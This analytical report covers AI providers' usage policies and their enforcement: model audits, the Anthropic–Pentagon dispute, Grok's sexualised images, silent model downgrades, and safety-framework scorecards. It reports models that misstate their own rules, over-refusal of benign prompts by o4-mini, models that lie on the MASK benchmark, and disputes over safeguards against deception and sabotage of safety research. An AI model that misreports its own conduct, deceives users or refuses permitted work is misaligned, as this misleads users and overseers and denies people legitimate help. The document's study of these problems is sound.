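These audits are out of date. Su's and Wu's teams collected their data before OpenAI introduced its new moderation model in September 2024. OpenAI has since merged its rules for builders into its usage policy and revised that policy again. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which matters a lot if most violations came from the models. Repeating the audits would require rewriting the test for the current rules, so the new violation rate would differ from the old one partly because the rules had changed.

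### Choosing what to measure against

The store audits checked for compliance with OpenAI's published rules. Other researchers have tested models against different documents, and one tested them against what the models said about themselves, so a model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Ahmed and colleagues used what they call behavioural specifications, in which a provider describes how its own model should respond. These cover far more than prohibited uses. For example, OpenAI's specification includes guidance that the model should refuse in about one sentence, without preaching, and usage policies have no equivalent. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's specification, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022. They used 20 prompts for each statement, or 2,360 in total.

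The study's main measure sets a low bar. A provider's model answers prompts written for that provider's specification, and the same model then judges whether the answers comply. Compliance rates were 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, so each company's model judged at least 18% of its own answers to break the company's rules. The prompts were meant to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

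The ranking is less reliable than the finding that a gap exists, because each company had a different test. A vague specification is easier to satisfy than a detailed one, and Google's score depends on rules for an older research system. Ahmed and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the test subject while generating the prompts, which may have made the questions harder for OpenAI's models.

The judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. OpenAI's specification required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges lowered their scores for it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. The same problem could affect any automated test of a usage policy, especially if the policy leaves words such as "spam" undefined.

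*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules* (Mittal, April 2026) audits GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini using rules the models supplied. Mittal had each model describe its own policy on 45 categories of harm, such as hate speech and copyright infringement, including whether it would refuse, under what conditions it would comply, and whether the framing of a request made a difference.

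Mittal then gave the models harmful and harmless-but-suspicious prompts from existing collections, which produced 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of cases in which a model behaved as its stated rule predicted:

| Model | Consistency | Categories in which it claimed to refuse everything | Categories without a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 20 | 13 |
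| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 34 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.25 | 36 | 0 |

All four models described the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. Most inconsistencies were cases where a model stated that it would always refuse and then complied.

Some of these contradictions were less serious than they sound. DeepSeek's model wrote that it would refuse any request for religious proselytising, then wrote a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post is harmless, but the claim that the model would refuse to write it was false. Mittal asked for precise rules and warned the models of a test, which may have pushed them toward absolute statements.

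A model can also score well by refusing nearly everything. On one set of prompts that look harmful but aren't, o4-mini refused every request for which Mittal had a valid answer, which made it consistent but unhelpful to people with innocent questions. If the 13 categories it failed to describe were counted as failures, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.57, just above GPT-4.1's.

As one check on the results, Mittal had GPT-4o classify the 180 stated rules again. It agreed with the original judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 156 of them (86.7%). Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the models under test, but it was one of them. GPT-4o's classifications showed no sign that DeepSeek had favoured itself.

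Refusal rates depended heavily on the prompts used. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful prompts in one collection but only 23% of differently worded versions of them. Two teams could therefore correctly report very different refusal rates for the same model, so rates are comparable only when they come from the same prompts.

Some testers write their own rules. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models against ten policies based partly on providers' usage policies, with 25 prompts for each. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, so the study also promotes it. One of the ten policies prohibits all sexually explicit writing, including fiction. OpenAI has no specific rule against that, so a model that wrote an explicit love scene for an adult novelist could fail this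 test without any breach of OpenAI's usage policy.

A failed test therefore means something different for each yardstick:

| Yardstick | Who wrote it | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider, for its customers | Someone could obtain or offer something prohibited |
| Specification | The provider, for its model | The model doesn't behave as the provider intended |
| Self-description | The model, in answer to questions | The model describes its own behaviour inaccurately |
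| The tester's rules | The tester | The model misses a standard that the provider may never have accepted |

Only the usage policy bears directly on whether revisions track enforcement. A specification is closer to what the provider trains its models to do, so a gap between the specification and a model's behaviour is evidence about how well the provider controls its product. What a model says about itself is the weakest guide to the provider's commitments, because the company may never have approved it.

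### An invented test of a revision

A researcher who wanted to know whether a revision changed refusals could use an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a dated event. Suppose a provider loosens one rule. The researcher writes prompts that fall under that rule, and others that fall under rules the revision left alone, and sends both sets to the model before and after the revision takes effect. These refusal rates are invented:

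| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened rule | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| Other rules | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

Refusals fell under the other rules too, perhaps because a model update made the provider's safeguards less cautious in general. Assuming that the update would have affected both sets equally, the part of the fall associated with the revision is

(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3 points.

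The next step is to work out how much of this could be chance. With 400 independent prompts in each of the four cells, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance difference, is

√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 400] ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9 points. The estimated effect is hardly bigger than that. If the revision had done nothing, a difference of 3 points or more in either direction would still turn up about 30% of the time.

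Researchers usually take an effect seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error. For an effect of 3 points, that would require roughly 1,500 prompts per cell, or 6,000 answers in all. Even then, a real effect of that size would reach the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,900 prompts per cell. AI Watchman's ten pages on abortion could reveal only a very large change.

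The prompts also have to be independent. Sending 15 prompts 100 times each gives 1,500 answers, but it mostly shows how the model handles those 15 requests. Repetition is useful for checking whether the model's answer to a particular prompt is stable. Using the same prompts before and after a change, as AI Watchman does, usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences between the prompts largely cancel out. The calculation above does not include that gain in precision.

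Several rounds of tests before and after the revision would be better than a single round before and after, because they would show whether refusals had already been falling, as the learning hypothesis predicts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this kind of learning at OpenAI, which investigates unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse and to improve its policies and enforcement.

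The gap between a revision's publication and its effective date also complicates testing. OpenAI published its latest revision a month before the rules took effect, and a provider could adjust its models on either date or in between. The researcher should therefore start testing before publication, because nobody can go back and test the model as it was.

Testing models around a single policy revision costs less than monitoring them permanently. Dai and colleagues paid about $55 for each round with GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 with GPT-5. They estimated that weekly rounds of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Sending every prompt 100 times would raise the yearly cost above $1 million. Tests of a usage rule would probably cost less, because Dai and colleagues had the models repeat whole encyclopedia articles, and most questions about a rule would be much shorter.

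### What refusals and listings leave out

The hardest problem for an event study is that model updates coincide with policy revisions. Both can have a common cause, such as products' growing ability to act as agents. If a new model handles legal questions better but is otherwise unchanged, refusals may fall for legal questions alone, and comparing them with refusals under other rules won't remove the new model's effect. It would help to also test an older model that remains available, as Dai and colleagues did when they kept querying GPT-4.1 after GPT-5 came out. But GPT-4.1's refusals also changed over time, so even an older model isn't a fixed point of comparison.

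Some revisions would not change how often a model refuses requests. OpenAI's narrower rule on licensed advice no longer covers a person who helps a neighbour with a lease, but if ChatGPT was already answering such questions, its refusals would not decrease. Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review mortgage recommendations applies to what the bank does after Claude has answered. A tester who asked for the chair seller's email would probably get it, because the request looks harmless.

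The tests of models also used text alone, so they would have missed misuse such as the sexualised images that users made with Grok.

These tests also do not measure warnings, suspensions or bans. If a provider let its model answer more freely but banned repeat offenders sooner, a test of refusals would detect only the first change. None of these studies would have detected Anthropic's bans of 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

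OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher would need its permission to measure bans by opening accounts and breaking the rules until the company reacted. The company would then know about the test and could watch those accounts more closely than the rest.

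## Cases in which providers had to apply or bend their rules

Unlike tests of refusals, a few cases that reached the courts or the press can show what a provider does when an important customer asks for a use that its rules prohibit. In the best documented case, Anthropic kept two rules even when the US government threatened to cut it off from federal work, but it had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for the government.

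### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of their terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists undisputed facts. By January 2026, the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

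In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, and stop it from working with any agency or with anyone tied to the Pentagon. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

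Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each rule. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. On weapons, he objected that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people. He added that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons rule later without contradicting itself.

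Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, replied that the military had no interest in either use. If so, the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

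On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One covers only the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, the California court ruled that this law did not cover Anthropic, because the company could not access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had deployed. The court also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

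The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

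Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its own restrictions. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the label too.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

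### What the refusal is evidence of

Keeping the two rules was a costly signal. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and it told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage, but even a $1 billion loss would have been five times the agreement's maximum value.

The courts disagreed about what caused the loss. If the California court is right, Anthropic might have lost only its Pentagon business by refusing quietly, and its other losses came from speaking out. The D.C. Circuit instead attributed the losses to the refusal itself. The losses Anthropic expected when it refused matter more for judging its commitment than either ruling. Hegseth had named the penalties two days earlier, so the company knew the risk. But it may also have hoped for a late deal, a win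 in court, or goodwill from customers and staff who admired the refusal, any of which would have made its losses smaller than the worst case.

The refusal reveals much less about whether the two rules would have worked. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude recorded for each one. If the Pentagon had broken a rule, Anthropic would probably have had to learn of it from a contractor or the press.

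Anthropic had indirect knowledge of how Claude was used in one sensitive operation abroad, and one of its executives questioned a contractor about it. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The case is evidence that Anthropic is flexible about the rest of its usage policy. It had already exempted military users from several public rules and was willing to give up most of the others. It also made adjustments for civilian agencies. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. That was probably sensible, since a public health agency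 has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. These examples don't show how Anthropic treats ordinary customers, such as a firm that sends unsolicited bulk email.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely match Anthropic's. But OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of clause that Anthropic had refused.

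Most of the limits in the contract follow existing law and policy. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon might therefore be able to loosen this limit by changing its policy. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. However, the published excerpt gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing.

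On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. That covers Amodei's example of purchased records, but not another concern Anthropic had raised, that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", because the wording applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance.

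OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own safeguards, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and says that its classifiers let it check independently whether the Pentagon respects the red lines. It also criticised other labs for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, which supports that criticism. Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Outsiders can't easily check either view, because the systems are classified.

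If OpenAI's description is accurate, Anthropic insisted on stricter wording that it couldn't enforce, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more ways to enforce it. A reader who compared only the text of the two contracts would favour Anthropic's, even if OpenAI's arrangement prevented more misuse.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) sets out principles for such work. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. They are more permissive on weapons than the red line in February's announcement. They do not categorically exclude systems that help select targets, and they do not require a person to approve each action as long as people decide the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

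OpenAI expects its decisions under these principles to build up like case law, but it promises only to share the precedents within the company and to announce any resulting changes to the principles.

### Government clauses and private contracts

Both companies' November 2026 usage policies allow such deals. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners", such as governments. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply.

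OpenAI's clause also states limits on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgment over the use of force that national security and law enforcement customers can't negotiate away. Anthropic's clause has no such minimum. Its public policy bans weapons work and surveillance in general terms, but it doesn't identify autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans as the two uses Anthropic would risk billions to prohibit, so readers couldn't have predicted from the policy alone which rules the company would give up.

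OpenAI made exceptions before its policy had a general clause on them. The policy already required approval for national security uses in October 2025, but the general clause first appeared in the version published on 21 October 2026, almost eight months after the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI was also already planning work with the Pentagon when it deleted "military and warfare" in January 2024. It is unclear when Anthropic added its clause, but the company was tailoring its terms by January 2026.

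A clause like this makes the public policy a poor guide to what any particular customer may do. Two providers could publish the same ban on tracking suspects "without our approval" even if one had approved nobody and the other had approved forty police forces. Testing the public models wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the police may use a version with different safeguards.

Outsiders know something about the Pentagon's terms only because Anthropic went to court and OpenAI chose to publish excerpts. OpenAI also changed its contract within days of announcing it, without changing its usage policy. A provider could reduce outsiders' uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing how many exceptions it has granted to each rule, and to what kinds of customers.

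### Grok and sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's model Grok generated sexualised images of children and women. Some uploaded photos of real women and asked Grok to undress them, although it sometimes produced pictures of women in small bikinis instead. xAI's terms already had a rule on child safety, which Davidson and colleagues recorded in November 2025. The terms had no specific rule on sexually explicit content, but they banned illegal activities, and the European Commission declared the images illegal. xAI therefore had grounds to act without revising its terms.

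The scale is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues, relaying an outside source, give a figure of at least 20,000 images since 25 December 2025 and mention that, in theory, users created another every few seconds. The two numbers don't fit together well. If the 20,000 images cover the 18 days up to the paper's date of 12 January, users made one every

18 × 86,400 / 20,000 ≈ 78 seconds.

A rate of one image every five seconds would give about 311,000 images over the same period. The lower figure may come from a sample or a shorter period. Neither figure separates children from adults or gives Grok's total image output, so they can't show what share of that output broke the rules.

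xAI responded that it would suspend users who made such images. Davidson and colleagues judged in mid-January that little had been done to stop them. A suspension comes after the image exists and punishes only the person who asked for it. A safeguard that blocks the request would protect the person in the photo, and xAI controls the model, so it was in a position to add one.

The case is strong evidence that a written rule can still be violated on a large scale. Stricter wording would have made little difference, because the safeguards failed.

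### Health products and cautious terms

In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products, although their terms treated health as a sensitive area. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January, while its service terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. OpenAI presented the product as a response to existing demand. By its count, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

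Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare can connect to clinical databases and has infrastructure designed for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic promoted it for coordinating patient care, running clinical trials and reviewing prior authorisations (insurers' advance approvals of treatment). The company's usage policy classed healthcare as a high-risk use that requires human review and disclosure.

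Davidson and colleagues see OpenAI's terms as somewhat at odds with its product, and Anthropic's launch as a strategic shift toward selling in an area where its terms are cautious. The criticism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. A user with a worrying test result may well treat ChatGPT's answer as a diagnosis despite the disclaimer in OpenAI's terms, which protects the company more than the user. Anthropic's policy never banned medical use, and a hospital complies with it if it has a doctor check Claude's recommendations and tells patients about the AI.

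Anthropic's November 2026 policy fits its health business more closely. Its exemption from human review for favourable decisions covers approving prior authorisation requests for care that a clinician has ordered. In January, Anthropic had promoted Claude for reviewing these requests. The policy also exempts general health information and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. The product may have influenced the rules, but there is also a safety argument for exempting approvals, since a wrongly approved treatment is still one that a clinician ordered.

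### Anthropic's silent downgrades

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card (the safety document published with a model) that it would silently send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. A researcher using Fable 5 to help build an AI system might therefore get weaker answers without knowing why.

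AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed course the next day. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would give developers a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic kept the downgrades themselves. It noted that its terms prohibit using Claude to build competing AI systems, a ban it called standard in the industry. It also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips and AI, and said the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work. Some critics wanted more than notices. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and give everyone else access.

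Anthropic introduced this form of enforcement and then made it visible without revising its usage policy, which stayed the same from September 2025 to November 2026. Even in the November text, which mentions safeguards that "may block or limit certain outputs", Anthropic doesn't promise to tell users when this happens. It made that promise only in a statement to the press, so it could withdraw the promise without revising the policy.

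Notices also matter to outside testers. When downgrades were silent, someone testing how Fable 5 answers questions about AI development could have been testing another model without knowing it. Silent downgrades also resembled a danger the Pentagon raised in court, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour in advance. Anthropic had disclosed the downgrades in the 319-page system card, which few customers are likely to read before sending a request.

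### Which cases become public

Publicity selects these cases, and it favours some kinds over others. Suppose that 100 customers ask a provider for exceptions, and it grants 80 and refuses 20. A satisfied customer has little reason to talk, so only 1% of the exceptions become public. A refused customer may complain or go to court, so 20% of the refusals do. On average, the public then hears of 0.8 exceptions and 4 refusals, and refusals make up

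4 / (4 + 0.8) ≈ 83%

of the known cases, although the provider refused only 20% of the requests. Anyone who judged this provider by the news would think it far stricter than it is.

The bias can also run the other way. Anyone can recognise a sexualised image of a child as a breach once it circulates, and journalists have strong reasons to report it. The millions of harmful requests that a provider may have blocked in the same month produce no image or news story. Misuse on a classified network may never become public, even if it is more serious.

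One case is enough to show that something can happen. Anthropic's refusal shows that a provider will sometimes risk a great deal of money for a rule, and the Grok case shows that a provider can leave a rule largely unenforced. The cases also establish the order of some events. For example, OpenAI signed a military contract months before its policy described a general procedure for exceptions. But neither these cases nor more news stories can show how often providers hold firm, give way or fail to notice a violation. To measure that, researchers would need a full list or a random sample of the requests and violations that a provider dealt with.

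## Usage policies beside other safety promises

A provider may write strict rules for its customers and still neglect its own safety commitments, since keeping those commitments can delay a product it wants to sell. Among the five providers whose rules Davidson and colleagues compared, those with broader usage policies tend to get better safety grades, but five companies are too few to establish a link. Critics also accuse the two companies with the broadest policies of retreating from promises about their own conduct.

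### Three scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the results. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades mostly reflect what the companies had written by the deadline, and some companies were only late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Meta and xAI among twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. (METR is a research nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models.)

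Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, which could mean that most companies protect their weights badly, or that they withhold details that could help thieves.

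The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent of the three. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

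Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, though the text of the report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

The institute concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company could also test its models carefully and still do badly on two of the institute's indicators, which are whether it completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a contested October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

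### Five providers in two rankings

Four of the six domains mostly concern a company's own actions or promises, so we can use the index as a rough test of whether companies with broad usage policies also tend to behave better. The first ranking below orders companies by the number of categories in which Davidson and colleagues found a rule in November 2025.

| Provider | Categories with a rule, of 15 | Rank | Safety index score | Rank |
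|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Google | 10 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 | 0.65 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Only DeepSeek and xAI differ, by one place each, so the correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

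Five providers can be ranked in only 120 different orders, and if the two rankings were unrelated, every order would be equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would then occur with probability 10/120, or about 0.083, which is above the 5% threshold that researchers usually apply. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal, which together have probability 2/120, or about 0.017, would fall below that threshold.

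If a second reader had found rules in two more categories for xAI, it would have ranked above DeepSeek, and the match would have been perfect. The result is too fragile to support a conclusion either way. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), puts the five providers in the same order, but it adds little evidence because most of its indicators and reviewers were the same.

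### Why the rankings could agree anyway

Strict usage policies and kept promises could have the same causes, so even a perfect match between them wouldn't show that the policies lead companies to keep their promises. A large company can afford lawyers to write a detailed usage policy and specialists to write a safety framework. Banks and hospitals may ask for both documents before they buy. If these causes explain the match, lengthening a usage policy without hiring anyone would not make a company safer.

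The comparison is also partly circular, because reviewers who graded these companies were partly grading their usage policies. One of the index's benchmarks, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and companies' own policies, and models score higher for refusing. A model trained to follow a broad usage policy should do well on it. The evidence on military use includes policy revisions themselves, among them OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare" and the exception Meta made for US government agencies in November 2024.

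This overlap probably didn't determine the grades, since Z.ai received a D- even though its model had the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94. But the scorecards are less independent than they may seem, because Klyman, who counted the prohibitions in 30 usage policies, also co-wrote AIR-Bench and the White House study.

One way to reduce the circularity is to use only tests of how models behave. The index includes the average of six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, on behavior such as lying under pressure and refusing dangerous questions about viruses. Anthropic's model had the best average, followed by those of OpenAI, xAI, Google and DeepSeek. With this measure, the correlation with the scope of usage policies falls to 0.7, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

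### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

Grades also don't show how promises fail. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group's best-known allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might enable significant cyber harm. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. It also states that the associated safeguards are active.

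*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires such models to have safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project argued that these safeguards were missing because it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

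OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

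Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. Two other outside commentators reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

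OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but its defence is weak in two respects. It explained the condition in the same document that announced the model, when it could have revised the framework first. It also admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, so the safeguards depended on a condition that nobody could measure well. The undefined rule on spam poses a similar problem, except that here the company was interpreting a rule that restricted its own product.

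The dispute matters legally because California's SB 53 has required large AI companies since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In July, Calvin raised a similar question about a different model, which OpenAI was using internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", at which OpenAI must add safeguards before continuing development.

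Watchtower also covers other companies. xAI's framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model. It then released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older evaluations applied, and later that the company had run additional ones.

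A provider can also shift a risk from its framework to its usage policy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through regulation or its existing usage restrictions. If so, customers would have to refrain from manipulating voters, but OpenAI would no longer have to test how well its models could do it, a weakening that someone reading only the usage policy would not see.

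### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a rewritten version that dropped this promise.

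Anthropic said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* more bluntly that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he thought the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. His argument has merit, since testing can get worse when honest results are penalized. But instead of removing the pause, Anthropic could have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

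Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives outsiders a role. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. The company also gave its staff more ways to report violations. Anthropic gave up a promise about its future conduct and offered more information about its current work instead.

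The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not satisfied, and one judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In Anthropic's defence, it had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

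Gallagher also criticizes Anthropic for satisfying SB 53 with a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before the law took effect. The detailed scaling policy therefore stayed voluntary, and Anthropic could weaken it without legal consequences.

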